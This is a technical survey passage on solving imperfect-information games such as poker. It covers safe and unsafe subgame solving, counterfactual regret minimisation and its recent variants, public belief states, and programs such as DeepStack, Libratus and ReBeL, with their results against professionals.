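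The risk depends on how much the opponent can still do inside the subgame. In rock-paper-scissors, the first player has no decisions left, so they can exploit a bad reply only by changing their earlier move. At the other extreme, Ganzfried and Sandholm describe a game in which the first player openly chooses one of several smaller games to play. Solving just the chosen game is completely safe. They also give a general condition for the cases in between. If any strategy that loses more than ε in the full game also loses more than δ to an opponent who changes only their play inside the subgame, then solving the subgame to within δ keeps full-game exploitability at ε or below. Ganzfried and Sandholm leave open whether poker meets a useful version of this condition.

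They also tried the method in no-limit hold'em, using a version of the program that won the 2014 computer competition. It solved the river afresh in each hand, starting from the ranges implied by its earlier strategy. In hands that reached the river, this gained 87 ± 50 thousandths of a big blind per hand against one of the two strongest programs from 2013 and 29 ± 25 against the other. These gains measure winnings against two particular opponents, but they don't measure how much a best response could win against the program.

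### Unsafe solving and the opt-out

Poker programs often start with a blueprint, an approximate strategy for the whole game that they compute in advance. During play, they solve the current subgame in more detail to improve on the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm use Coin Toss to compare ways of doing this.

The guesser gets one more option, to forfeit, which pays the owner 1 and is never a good idea. Under the blueprint, the owner plays three quarters of heads coins and half of tails coins. The guesser says heads half the time, says tails a quarter of the time and forfeits otherwise. Against this guesser, the owner earns 0 by playing a heads coin and 0.50 by playing a tails coin. The owner's best reply is to sell heads and play tails.

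The payoffs lead to these results:

| Method | How often the guesser says heads | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 50%, with 25% forfeits | 0.50 |
| Unsafe solving | 100% | 0.75 |
| Re-solving | 50% to 75% | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| Max-margin | 62.5% | 0.375 |
| Max-margin with reach solving | 50% | 0.25 |
| Equilibrium | 25% | 0 |

Unsafe solving assumes that the owner followed the blueprint, under which three quarters of heads coins and half of tails coins reach the guesser. Since 60% of played coins are heads, the guesser's best reply is to always say heads. But the owner can then play only tails coins and win every time, so the guesser would have done better to keep the blueprint.

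Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013) prevent this in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* by letting the opponent opt out of the subgame. Their method, re-solving, first calculates what the opponent could earn with each hand by entering the subgame and playing as well as possible against the blueprint. This is called a counterfactual value because it assumes that the opponent tried to reach the subgame with that hand. In Coin Toss, the value is 0 for heads and 0.50 for tails.

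The program then solves a modified subgame called a gadget game. The opponent receives a hand, with no assumption about which hands they would have played this way, and either enters the subgame or leaves with an opt-out payoff equal to the hand's counterfactual value. If the program's new strategy let any hand earn more than its opt-out payoff, the opponent would enter with that hand. The program can always avoid this because the blueprint holds every hand to its opt-out payoff.

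The new strategy is therefore no more exploitable than the blueprint. An opponent playing a best response chooses the branch worth the most to them with each hand. If entering the subgame is worth no more to them than before with any hand, and the rest of the game hasn't changed, their best response can't earn more overall.

In rock-paper-scissors, re-solving from the equilibrium gives each throw an opt-out payoff of 0. Always replying with rock is no longer a solution, because paper would earn 1 against it. Only a reply that chooses each throw a third of the time keeps all three from earning more than 0 on average.

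In Coin Toss, the guesser must say heads at least half the time to limit heads coins to a value of 0, and tails at least a quarter of the time to limit tails coins to 0.50. The blueprint meets both conditions, so re-solving might return it unchanged, including the forfeits. Burch and colleagues designed the method partly to save memory, since a program can store only the counterfactual values and rebuild the strategy when needed. Re-solving therefore sometimes only has to recover the blueprint.

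### Looking for an improvement

Schmid and colleagues developed max-margin solving to improve on the blueprint. For each hand the opponent could hold, the margin is how much less the opponent can win with it against the new strategy than against the blueprint. The program makes the smallest margin as large as possible.

If the guesser says heads with probability g and never forfeits, the margins are

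heads: 0 − (1 − 2g) = 2g − 1

tails: 0.50 − (2g − 1) = 1.50 − 2g.

The margins are equal at g = 5/8, where both are 0.25. Like re-solving, max-margin never makes the blueprint more exploitable. If the opponent's best response enters the subgame with a particular hand, exploitability falls by at least that hand's margin times the probability of reaching the subgame with it. Here the owner's best response plays tails coins, which come up half the time, so exploitability falls by at least 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The actual fall, from 0.50 to 0.375, equals this minimum.

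Max-margin still defends too much against heads coins. The guesser holds them to −0.25 in play, even though the owner could sell them for 0.50 and so has no reason to play them. Brown and Sandholm's reach solving accounts for this. Against the blueprint, an owner who plays a heads coin gives up 0.50 by not selling it. Reach solving adds this amount, called a gift, to the opt-out payoff for heads, which becomes 0.50. Tails coins have no gift because playing them was already the better choice.

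Re-solving with the gift allows the guesser to say heads at any rate from 25% to 75%, which includes the equilibrium rate of 25%. Adding the gift to max-margin gives a rate of 50%, since both margins are then 0.50. This is better than max-margin alone, but it is still twice the equilibrium rate.

A program also has to avoid using the same gift more than once. Suppose that after the owner plays the coin, a second coin is flipped publicly, and the blueprint guesses heads half the time after either result. Playing a heads coin is worth 0, so the gift is again 0.50. If the guesser always says tails after one result and follows the blueprint after the other, playing a heads coin earns 0.50 on average, the same as selling it. If the guesser always says tails after both results, playing a heads coin earns 1, which is more than selling it.

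In hold'em, the shared cards act as the second coin. Each deal has only one flop, but a program that would use the whole gift on any flop is effectively using it on all of them. The gift can also disappear if the program would have improved its play in the other branch. Brown and Sandholm's guaranteed version therefore divides the gift among the flops and counts gifts only from alternatives that end the hand immediately.

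All of these methods measure improvement relative to the blueprint, which may be far from equilibrium. In Coin Toss, playing a tails coin earns 0.50 against the blueprint but −0.50 in equilibrium. If the guesser used the equilibrium values as opt-out payoffs, the only solution would be to guess heads 25% of the time.

A real program has to estimate those values, and bad estimates can make its strategy more exploitable than the blueprint. For max-margin, Brown and Sandholm prove that if no estimate is off by more than Δ, exploitability is at most 2Δ above the lowest level achievable by changing play in the subgames. Even a poor strategy can provide good estimates. For a shortened form of hold'em, they solved a simplified version, called an abstraction, that was only 0.02% of the full size. A best response could win 112 thousandths of a big blind per hand against one of the resulting strategies,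 but the second player's average winnings in the abstraction were 35 thousandths, close to the true figure of about 37.

### How much the repairs help in poker

Burch and colleagues tested re-solving in Leduc hold'em, a small game with a six-card deck, one private card for each player, one shared card and two betting rounds. They began with an almost exact equilibrium, then discarded and rebuilt its second-round strategy. Exploitability kept falling towards zero as the re-solving calculation ran longer, but with unsafe solving it levelled off at about 0.080 chips per hand, even though the ranges were correct.

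Another experiment started from a flawed strategy, which treated some shared cards as identical and could be exploited for 0.382 chips per hand. Re-solving reduced this to between 0.23 and 0.29, while unsafe solving resulted in 0.39. Against the original flawed strategy, however, unsafe solving won about 0.004 chips more per hand. It can therefore be the better choice for a player who has reliable information about how the opponent reached the subgame.

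Schmid reports margins from about 2,000 river subgames in no-limit hold'em, with a big blind of 100 chips. The blueprint came from an improved version of a program that finished second in a 2014 competition. The smallest margin averaged 101 chips with max-margin, 9 with re-solving and −519 with unsafe solving. A negative margin means at least one opposing hand can earn more than it could against the blueprint. The smallest margin describes only the worst hand, so full-game exploitability need not rise by the same amount.

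Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability directly in two shortened games, one ending after the flop betting and the other after the turn betting. Their blueprints grouped the hands on the final street, and the subgame solvers then treated every hand separately. The results below are in thousandths of a big blind per hand. For comparison, a player who folds every hand in ordinary heads-up hold'em loses 750.

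| Method | Flop game, 2,000 groups | Flop game, 30,000 groups | Turn game, 20,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | 165.2 | 41.4 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe solving | 38.2 | 396.8 | 79.3 |
| Re-solving | 101.7 | 23.1 | 251.8 |
| Max-margin | 77.9 | 19.5 | 234.4 |
| Max-margin with reach solving | 72.2 | 18.8 | 233.5 |
| Re-solving with estimated values | 41.9 | 30.1 | 76.4 |
| The same with reach solving and an allowance for errors | 38.5 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

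Unsafe solving was among the best methods in two of these tests, but in the other it made a good blueprint nearly ten times as exploitable. The methods with a guarantee always reduced exploitability, though often by much less. Reach solving added little to max-margin because the program had to divide each gift among so many boards, including 1,755 distinct flops. Giving every board a larger share reduced exploitability further in these tests, to 175.5 in the turn game, but weakened the guarantee. In another test, Brown and Sandholm increased the shares so much that the result was worse than max-margin alone.

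The most reliable method combined estimated values, reach solving and an allowance for errors in the estimates. Without that allowance, a program may reject a strategy because it lets one opposing hand earn slightly more than estimated, even if it greatly reduces what another hand can earn.

### Choosing among equally good solutions

A gadget game usually has many solutions. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) show in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* that solutions with the same value in the gadget game can perform very differently in the full game.

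In the simplest example, one player secretly picks heads or tails. The guesser wins 1 for a correct guess, gets nothing for a wrong one, and loses 1 for forfeiting. Guessing each side half the time earns 0.50 on average, whatever the other player picks. The blueprint strategy forfeits half the time and guesses heads the other half, so it averages 0 against heads and −0.50 against tails.

Re-solving only requires the guesser to do at least that well against each pick. The perfect strategy meets this condition, but so does the blueprint. The picker can opt out either way, so the guesser's strategy inside the subgame doesn't affect the result of the gadget game.

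Max-margin's only solution here is to guess heads 75% of the time and tails 25%. This improves on the blueprint by 0.75 against either pick, but averages only 0.25 against a player who always picks tails. Re-solving can therefore find a better strategy than max-margin, contrary to the common view that max-margin is always superior.

Kubíček and colleagues propose choosing a solution that would still be sensible if the opponent sometimes entered the subgame by mistake. The solver gives each opposing hand a tiny chance of entering, finds an equilibrium, and takes its limit as those chances shrink towards zero. They call the result a gadget game sequential equilibrium. They recommend making the chances proportional to how often each hand would reach the subgame under the blueprint. This uses the same range information as unsafe solving but keeps the opt-out's guarantee.

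In both guessing games, this refinement rules out forfeiting, but it doesn't always lower exploitability. In Coin Toss, 60% of the coins played under the blueprint are heads, so in the refined solution the guesser says heads 75% of the time, the most the opt-out payoffs allow. That does better against an owner who follows the blueprint, but a best response still wins 0.50.

Kubíček and colleagues tested the refinement in Leduc hold'em, five-card Goofspiel (a bidding game), and liar's dice with one four-sided die per player. For each game they used 20 random blueprints and 25 taken from different stages of counterfactual regret minimisation, an algorithm that improves a strategy through repeated self-play. They compared the refined solutions with those the algorithm normally finds in the same gadget games.

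The refinement never made the results worse in these tests, and in some cases it cut exploitability by more than half. It helped re-solving more than it helped max-margin, and in Leduc hold'em refined re-solving did better than max-margin. Unsafe solving did well with poor blueprints but got worse as the blueprints improved. Refined re-solving performed about as well as unsafe solving, without the risk of becoming more exploitable than the blueprint. The refined solutions took more iterations, but stopping early gave results no worse than leaving out the refinement. Kubíček and colleagues have not yet tested the method in Texas hold'em.

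Choosing better among a gadget game's solutions can't help if the game excludes the right strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the second player's blueprint is always to throw rock. The first player's opt-out payoffs for rock, paper and scissors are 0, 1 and −1. To keep scissors from earning more than −1, the second player has to throw rock every time, so both re-solving and max-margin return the blueprint, and the first player can win every round with paper.

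## Computing a strategy over complete sequences

A program that starts from a bad enough blueprint can't repair it one subgame at a time, so it needs a way to compute a strategy for the whole game at once.

The oldest method lists every complete plan for both players and puts the average result of each pair of plans in a table. It then finds the best mixture of plans by linear programming, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. Kuhn's three-card game has 64 plans per player, so the table has 4,096 entries.

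Every extra two-way decision doubles the number of plans. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, by Bowling, Burch and colleagues, puts the number of plans in Leduc hold'em above 10^86, even though the game has a six-card deck and only 288 information sets.

### Sequences instead of plans

Most of the table is redundant. A plan for Kuhn's game covers all three cards, but a player holds only one, and only the part of the plan for that card affects the result. The sequence form therefore replaces plans with sequences of a player's own actions. *Efficient Computation of Equilibria for Extensive Two-Person Games* (Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel, 1996) used this form to compute equilibria. Romanovskii had published the idea in 1962, but few researchers knew of it before the 1990s.

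Each sequence has a variable x, the probability that the player's strategy makes all of its choices. A first player with the Queen has four sequences, and their probabilities must satisfy

x(bet) + x(check) = 1

x(check, fold) + x(check, call) = x(check).

*Efficient Learning in Polyhedral Games via Best Response Oracles* (2023) describes these equations as probability flow constraints, because the probability entering an information set must equal the probability leaving it. A player who checks 80% of Queens and then calls half the time has x(check, call) = 0.4. Dividing 0.4 by 0.8 gives the calling rate of 50%.

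The probability of a complete history is the product of one part for each player and one for chance. If y stands for the second player's sequence probabilities and c for the chance of the deal, the first player's average result is

u(x, y) = Σ c(z) × x(z) × y(z) × payoff(z),

where the sum runs over every way z that a hand can end. Kuhn's game has 30 endings, five for each of the six deals. When y is fixed, the formula is linear in x. It would not be linear in the ordinary action probabilities, because checking and then calling would multiply two unknowns together.

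The first player wants the x that does best against the most damaging reply. To find it, the linear program adds a variable q for each of the second player's information sets, which can't exceed what the first player would win after any reply there. Suppose the second player has the Queen and faces a bet, and the first player bets the Jack with probability a and the King with probability k. Each deal has a chance of 1/6, so

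q ≤ (a + k)/6 if the second player folds

q ≤ (2k − 2a)/6 if the second player calls.

The two limits are equal when k = 3a, which means three value bets for every bluff at equilibrium. The program maximises the sum of six such variables and finds a maximum of −1/18. In games where the second player acts more than once, the limits also include the variables for that player's later decisions.

The program has one variable for each sequence, one variable for each of the opponent's information sets and one payoff for each ending, so its size grows in proportion to the game tree. In 2005, Gilpin and Sandholm used the sequence form to solve Rhode Island hold'em, a simplified poker game with 3.94 million information sets.

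### Kuhn's theorem and perfect recall

The sequence form relies on perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they have seen or done. Under perfect recall, all the histories in an information set share the same sequence of the player's own earlier actions. The flow constraints depend on this because each information set must receive its probability from a single sequence.

Kuhn proved that a player with perfect recall gains nothing by choosing a complete plan at random before the game instead of randomising at each decision. For every mixture of plans, some set of action probabilities produces the same results against any opponent.

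Suppose a player tosses a coin before the deal, planning to bet every Queen after heads, and to check every Queen and call any bet after tails. An equivalent strategy bets a Queen half the time and otherwise checks, then calls any bet. The heads plan may include an instruction to fold a Queen after a check and a bet, but that instruction has no effect because the heads plan never checks a Queen.

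Without perfect recall, the equivalence can fail. Suppose a player chooses left or right twice but forgets the first choice before making the second. The player could toss a coin in advance and go left twice on heads or right twice on tails. A player who randomises separately at each decision can't do this, because they must use the same probability both times. If they choose each side with probability one half, they go left once and right once in half of all games.

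When players forget information they once had (imperfect recall), an equilibrium need not exist. Finding the strategy with the highest guaranteed expected payoff is also NP-hard, so no known method is fast in general (Bošanský, Čermák and colleagues, 2016, *Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall*).

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Linear programming needs too much memory to solve very large games. According to Bowling and colleagues, the memory needed by efficient linear programming methods grows with the square of the number of information sets. In 2007, Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. CFR's memory use grows only in proportion to the number of information sets.

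Regret is how much more a player would have won by always choosing a particular action. CFR keeps a running total for every action at every information set. It usually starts with each player choosing all actions equally often, and then repeats four steps:

1. Work forward from the deal to find the reach probability of every history, keeping the parts due to each player and to chance separate.

2. Work back from the endings to find the counterfactual value of each action a at each information set I:

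   v(I, a) = Σ π₋ᵢ(h) × (average result of taking a at h).

The sum runs over the histories h in I, and π₋ᵢ(h) is the probability that chance and the opponent make the choices leading to h.

3. Add v(I, a) − v(I) to the total regret for a, where v(I) is the average value under the current strategy.

4. Set the next strategy by regret matching: choose each action in proportion to its total regret, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, choose all actions equally often.

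The player's own earlier actions don't affect π₋ᵢ, so a first player who currently bets every Queen still learns how to play a Queen after a check. Otherwise, the program could undervalue checking just because it had never learned to play the rest of the hand.

### One update for the Queen

Suppose every strategy in Kuhn's game is still uniform, and the second player has the Queen and faces a bet. The first player has either the Jack or the King. Each deal has probability 1/6, and the first player bets either card half the time, so each history has weight 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12.

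A call wins 2 against the Jack and loses 2 against the King, counting the ante. A fold loses 1 in both cases. The values are

v(call) = 1/12 × 2 − 1/12 × 2 = 0

v(fold) = −1/12 − 1/12 = −1/6.

The current strategy calls half the time, so its value is −1/12. The regret is +1/12 for calling and −1/12 for folding, and the next strategy always calls.

The first player's earlier action enters through the weights. If that player bets the Jack with probability a and the King with probability k, the weights are a/6 and k/6, and

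v(call) − v(fold) = (3a − k)/6.

The price of a call is the same in every row below, but the first update gives three different strategies:

| Jacks bet | Kings bet | Value of calling | Value of folding | Next strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Half | 0 | −1/6 | Always call |
| A sixth | Half | −1/9 | −1/9 | Call half the time |
| None | Half | −1/6 | −1/12 | Always fold |

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) tests a version of fictitious play without these weights. In fictitious play, each player repeatedly finds a best reply to the opponent's past play. This version treats all of the opponent's possible cards as equally likely at every decision, whatever the opponent has done. In Kuhn's game, its exploitability gets stuck at 0.33, six times what the first player loses per hand at equilibrium.

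### Why the average converges

CFR's guarantee applies to the average strategy over all iterations. The strategies from individual iterations can vary widely. If both players update at the same time in Kuhn's game, the first player bets with a Jack half the time in the first iteration, every time in the second and three eighths of the time in the third.

Zinkevich and colleagues prove that a player's regret for the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at that player's information sets. The program can therefore reduce each of them separately. After T iterations, the average regret per iteration is at most

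Δ × N × √A / √T,

where Δ is the difference between the player's best and worst possible results, N is the number of that player's information sets and A is the largest number of actions at any of them. Halving the bound takes four times as many iterations.

Low regret leads to an equilibrium because the payoff is linear in each player's sequence probabilities. Let xₜ and yₜ be the strategies in iteration t, and let x̄ and ȳ be their averages. The first player's average result from using one strategy x against every yₜ is then the same as the result of using it against ȳ. If neither player's average regret is above ε, then

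max over x of u(x, ȳ) − average of u(xₜ, yₜ) ≤ ε

average of u(xₜ, yₜ) − min over y of u(x̄, y) ≤ ε.

Adding these lines cancels the average result and leaves

max over x of u(x, ȳ) − min over y of u(x̄, y) ≤ 2ε.

The left side is the exploitability of x̄ plus that of ȳ, so both averages are close to equilibrium. The argument does not limit the exploitability of the last strategies, x_T and y_T. Players who cycle through rock, paper and scissors are fully exploitable in every round, even though their average strategies approach one third for each move.

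The program has to average sequence probabilities across iterations. To get action probabilities, it weights each iteration's strategy at an information set by how likely the player's own actions were to lead there. For the coin-tossing player with the Queen, the plan that never checks gets no weight in the calling rate after a check, because it never leads there.

The bound is usually very loose. In Kuhn's game, Δ is 4, N is 6 and A is 2, so guaranteeing an average regret of 0.01 would take about 11.5 million iterations. Zinkevich and colleagues ran a version that sampled the cards in each iteration on a simplified form of limit hold'em with 57 million information sets. They ran 2 billion iterations in less than 14 days on four processors. A best response within the simplified game could then win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand. The general bound was still far larger than the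 most a player can lose in a hand, although they also derived a tighter bound for poker.

### Solving limit hold'em

The program Cepheus used CFR+, a faster variant of CFR developed by Oskari Tammelin. CFR+ resets any negative total regret to zero after every iteration, so an action that did badly earlier can be played again as soon as it becomes useful.

In the Kuhn example, the first player bets every card in the second iteration. The second player's Queen then has a total regret of 1/12 for calling and −5/12 for folding. If the first player switches to betting every King and no Jacks, the total for folding rises by 1/6 per iteration. Under ordinary CFR, the second player therefore keeps calling every bet with the Queen until three such iterations have passed. If the negative total is first reset to zero, the second player folds the Queen two thirds of the time after one iteration.

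In 2015, Bowling and colleagues reported that their program Cepheus had essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em. Merging hands that differ only in the names of the suits leaves 1.38 × 10^13 information sets. Storing the regrets and the strategy would have taken 262 terabytes, but compression reduced this to less than 17. The researchers divided the game into 110,565 subgames and spread them over a cluster of 200 computers with 24 processor cores each. Each iteration took about an hour, and all 1,579 took 68.5 days, which is equivalent to 900 years on a single core.

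A best response to the final strategy wins an average of 0.000986 big blinds per game. To judge whether this is small enough, Bowling and colleagues imagine an opponent who plays that best response without error for 70 years, at 200 games an hour and 12 hours a day. Even after that many games, an edge below about 0.00105 big blinds per game can't be distinguished from luck at the usual 95% confidence level. At equilibrium, the dealer, who posts the small blind, wins an average of between 0.0877 and 0.0897 big blinds per game.

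The published strategy is the one from the last iteration. Bowling and colleagues also computed the average strategy, but discarded it because it was more exploitable. They didn't need the theoretical guarantee because they could measure the final strategy's exploitability directly by calculating a best response to it.

### Faster methods in 2025 and 2026

CFR+ also updates the players in turn, so the second player responds to the strategy the first has just produced. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, report that this alternation routinely makes CFR ten to a hundred times faster, for reasons that remain largely unexplained. On a family of two-action games, they gave a predictive method the same information about the opponent's new strategy that alternation uses, and its final strategies were still between 5 and 154 times further from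 equilibrium than those from alternation. This is evidence against the popular explanation that alternation works like predicting the opponent's next strategy.

Several recent variants combine alternation with prediction. Predictive CFR+ uses the latest regret as its prediction of the next one, so that regret counts twice when the algorithm chooses the next strategy. In *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) count it one and a half times instead. For games written as a single table of payoffs, they prove that the average strategy's distance from equilibrium then shrinks in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T. The individual strategies also converge to an equilibrium, which they can fail to do with simultaneous updates.

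Nguyen and colleagues compared six leading variants on 15 games, measuring how long each took to reach three levels of exploitability. In the 33 comparisons where at least three variants reached the target, half prediction came first or tied for first 14 times and finished in the top three 30 times. But DCFR+, which gives less weight to regrets from early iterations, was fastest on the three no-limit hold'em subgames. It made the top three only eight times across all the games, so the best variant for poker may do poorly on other games.

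In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite the code of CFR+ and kept the versions that performed best. The resulting algorithm, VAD-CFR, had the lowest exploitability after 1,000 iterations on 15 of 18 small games. Its most important rule leaves the first 500 iterations out of the average strategy. Removing that rule typically made exploitability about a hundred times higher on games outside the training set, while removing the volatility tracking that gives the algorithm its name raised it by only about 7%.

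Other work speeds up each iteration without changing the algorithm. A game's structure doesn't change between iterations, so Li and Huang (2026), in *GPU-CFR*, work out the sequence of operations once and replay it on a graphics processor (GPU). On eight games, this was 30 to 80 times faster than the best earlier GPU program. An iteration on a no-limit turn subgame with 83,040 information sets took 0.397 milliseconds. On a small river subgame, the solver described in *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) reached about one-seventh the exploitability of the open-source program PokerRL in the same time.

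These speed-ups have different baselines, so they can't simply be multiplied together.

### The size of no-limit hold'em

Even in limit hold'em, much of the game's size comes from remembering earlier bets. The betting can reach the river in 7 × 9 × 9 = 567 ways, so each combination of cards and river bets appears in 567 different information sets. No-limit hold'em has vastly more betting histories because a player can choose almost any whole-dollar amount. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* gives the size of three versions from the Annual Computer Poker Competition and the memory that a standard form of CFR would need (a yottabyte is about 10^24 bytes):

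| Game | Information sets | Memory for CFR |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 3.19 × 10^14 | 523 terabytes |
| No-limit, blinds of $1 and $2, stacks of $400 | 1.39 × 10^48 | 2.4 × 10^24 yottabytes |
| No-limit, blinds of $1 and $2, stacks of $1,000 | 7.23 × 10^72 | 1.2 × 10^49 yottabytes |
| No-limit, blinds of $50 and $100, stacks of $20,000 | 6.38 × 10^161 | 1.1 × 10^138 yottabytes |

Running each iteration 80 times faster makes no practical difference in games this large. Both players start with 200 big blinds in the first and last no-limit games. The last is more than 10^113 times larger mainly because it divides the same stack into finer amounts, but a player with $20,000 probably gains little by treating a bet of $99 differently from a bet of $101.

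## How much of the history can be forgotten

In limit hold'em, the betting can reach the river in 567 ways, but those histories produce only 16 pot sizes. Each player has put in between 1 and 16 big blinds, and the same player always acts first on the river. Histories with the same pot size still can't be treated as one situation, because different betting leaves the players with different ranges.

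### The public belief state

If a program keeps the ranges, it can forget the bets that produced them. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) calls the remaining information a public belief state. In hold'em it consists of the shared cards, the pot, the stacks, the player to act and both players' ranges. In the middle of a street, the state also includes the bet a player faces and the size of the last raise, which sets the minimum for the next one.

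The public belief state contains everything that affects the rest of the hand. The pot and stacks determine which bets are legal, and the cards and the money determine who wins and how much. The players could therefore start a new game from this point. A dealer would draw a pair of hands with the probabilities given by the ranges and put the pot on the table, and the betting would continue. Two histories with the same public belief state lead to the same new game, with the same value.

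Suppose the pot is 100 on the flop and each player has 1,000 left. In one hand, the first player bets 100 on the flop, the second calls, and both check the turn. In another, both check the flop, then the first player bets 100 on the turn and the second calls. Either way, the players reach the river with 300 in the pot and 900 each. If the board and the ranges also match, they should play the two rivers identically. But the ranges usually won't match because, for example, a player with a flush draw may call when two cards are still to come but fold when only one is.

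Brown and colleagues explain the idea with a game in which each player holds one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. Only a referee sees the cards. On their turn, players announce how likely they would be to take each action with each card, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities for the card they actually hold. An announcement contains 156 numbers, one for each of three actions with each of 52 cards, and another 104 probabilities describe what both players might hold. The players have no private information, so this version resembles chess, but it has the same optimal strategies as the game in which players see their own cards.

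Forgetting the bets doesn't make the description short. With 1,326 possible hands for each player, a public belief state in hold'em contains 2,652 probabilities.

### What the ranges leave out

A public belief state, which combines the public state of the game with the probabilities of each player's possible hands, determines the value of the remaining game. However, a best reply to an opponent's correct range can still be exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always playing rock is a best reply to an opponent who chooses all three moves equally often, but that opponent can exploit it by switching to paper.

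Brown and colleagues use a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any round involving scissors is worth two points instead of one. The equilibrium is to throw rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. If a program calculates 40.01% rock and 39.99% paper for the first player, the second player's best response is to throw paper every time, which loses two points a round to an opponent who always throws scissors.

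One remedy is for the program to keep the opponent's counterfactual values along with its own range, as in re-solving. It can then solve the rest of the hand safely without knowing the opponent's range, because solving the gadget game produces a suitable one.

### DeepStack

DeepStack stores just these two lists during a hand: the probability of each hand it could hold, and a value for each hand the opponent could hold. Moravčík and colleagues call the method continual re-solving. DeepStack computes a new strategy every time it has to act, uses it for one action and then discards it. It updates the lists as follows:

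- After its own action, it updates its range by Bayes' rule and takes the opponent's values from the solution it has just computed.
- After a new shared card, it removes impossible hands from its range and takes the opponent's values for that card from its last solution.
- After the opponent's action, it changes nothing.

The last rule works because the stored values cover every reply the opponent could have made. If DeepStack holds each hand to its stored value after the actual bet, the opponent gains nothing by choosing that bet. DeepStack also doesn't have to round an unusual bet to a familiar size, since its next calculation starts from the real pot.

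Before the flop and on the flop, solving to the end of the hand would take too long, so DeepStack looks ahead only to the end of the current street. There, a neural network estimates the value of every hand for both players. The network receives the pot, the shared cards and both ranges, but not the betting history. The ranges change with each iteration of the solver, so DeepStack has to run the network again each time. The researchers trained one network on 10 million random turn situations and another on a million random flop situations.

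They prove that if the network's errors are below ε and the solver runs T iterations at each decision, exploitability is less than

k₁ε + k₂/√T,

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. The proof assumes that the solver considers every legal bet. In practice DeepStack considers only a few sizes, which lets it solve each situation in under five seconds on one graphics card but removes the guarantee.

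### Letting the opponent choose

*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* avoids valuing every possible pair of ranges. Where the lookahead stops, the opponent chooses one of several strategies for the rest of the hand, without seeing the program's cards. In the rock-paper-scissors variant, the program chooses a throw and the opponent then picks "always rock", "always paper" or "always scissors". The program has to use the 40-40-20 mixture to do well against all three.

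A complete list of opposing strategies would be far too long for hold'em, but a few are enough to play well. The program Modicum gives the opponent a choice of ten strategies at the end of the first street and four at the end of the flop. One of the four is the blueprint, and the other three are versions of it that fold, call or raise more often.

Modicum beat the 2016 computer champion, Baby Tartanian8, by 6 ± 5 thousandths of a big blind per hand and the 2018 champion, Slumbot, by 11 ± 9. With only one value at each stopping point, it lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 10 ± 8 and to Slumbot by 1 ± 15. Modicum took 700 core hours to prepare, compared with more than a million for DeepStack. But Modicum's method needs a reasonable blueprint to start from, while DeepStack's network learns values without one.

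### ReBeL

Brown and colleagues built ReBeL, which learns the values of public belief states by playing against itself. They compare training on random situations, as DeepStack did, to learning Go from boards with stones scattered at random. In a shortened form of hold'em, a network trained on random ranges learned nothing useful. A network trained through self-play became about as hard to exploit as a strategy from 125 iterations of CFR on the full game.

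ReBeL also stays safe in a different way, by picking a random iteration of its calculation during play and assuming that both players are using the strategies from that iteration. The reply it chooses may be exploitable by itself, but even an opponent who knows the method can't tell which iteration ReBeL picked. In the rock-paper-scissors variant, for example, ReBeL can choose rock with certainty as long as it does so 40% of the time. Brown and colleagues prove that, with an accurate value network, ReBeL plays an approximate equilibrium on average without storing the opponent's counterfactual values.

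The network's input grows with the number of private situations a player could be in, which is manageable in hold'em but impractical in some forms of chess with hidden pieces. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) uses a different method for such games and reports superhuman play in one of them, Fog of War chess.

### The matches against professionals

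These are the main results against human players, in thousandths of a big blind per hand with 95% margins:

| Program | Opponents | Hands | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack, 2016 | 33 professionals | 44,852 | 486 ± 40 |
| Libratus, 2017 | Four heads-up specialists | 120,000 | 147 ± 77 |
| ReBeL, 2020 | One of those specialists, Dong Kim | 7,500 | 165 ± 135 |

DeepStack's figure is adjusted for luck; its actual winnings were 492 ± 220. The adjustment method, AIVAT, estimates how much of each result came from the cards and the program's own random choices, and subtracts that amount without favouring either side. Martin Sturc had the best adjusted result of the players who finished their matches on time. He won 515 per hand from DeepStack, but Moravčík and colleagues estimate that he would have lost 70 ± 119 with average luck.

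The win rates don't show that DeepStack was stronger than Libratus. DeepStack's opponents were professionals, but most didn't specialize in heads-up play, and only 11 of the 33 completed the 3,000 hands they were asked to play. Libratus played against four of the best specialists, who were each playing for a share of $200,000.

Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes how Libratus combined a blueprint with safe solving during play. The blueprint treats every hand separately before the flop and on the flop, but it sorts 55 million possibilities on the turn into 2.5 million groups and 2.4 billion on the river into 1.25 million. By design, it also forgets some of the earlier cards. On the turn and river, Libratus used the blueprint only to estimate the opponent's values. It then solved the rest of the hand with every private hand separate, and did so again whenever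 the opponent made a bet that wasn't already included in the calculation.

Commercial programs now compute strategies during play too. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) report that their company's program, GTO Wizard AI, beat Slumbot by 194 ± 41 over 150,000 hands in 2022. *PokerSkill* (2026) still treats it as the state of the art and uses it as the only opponent for testing language models.

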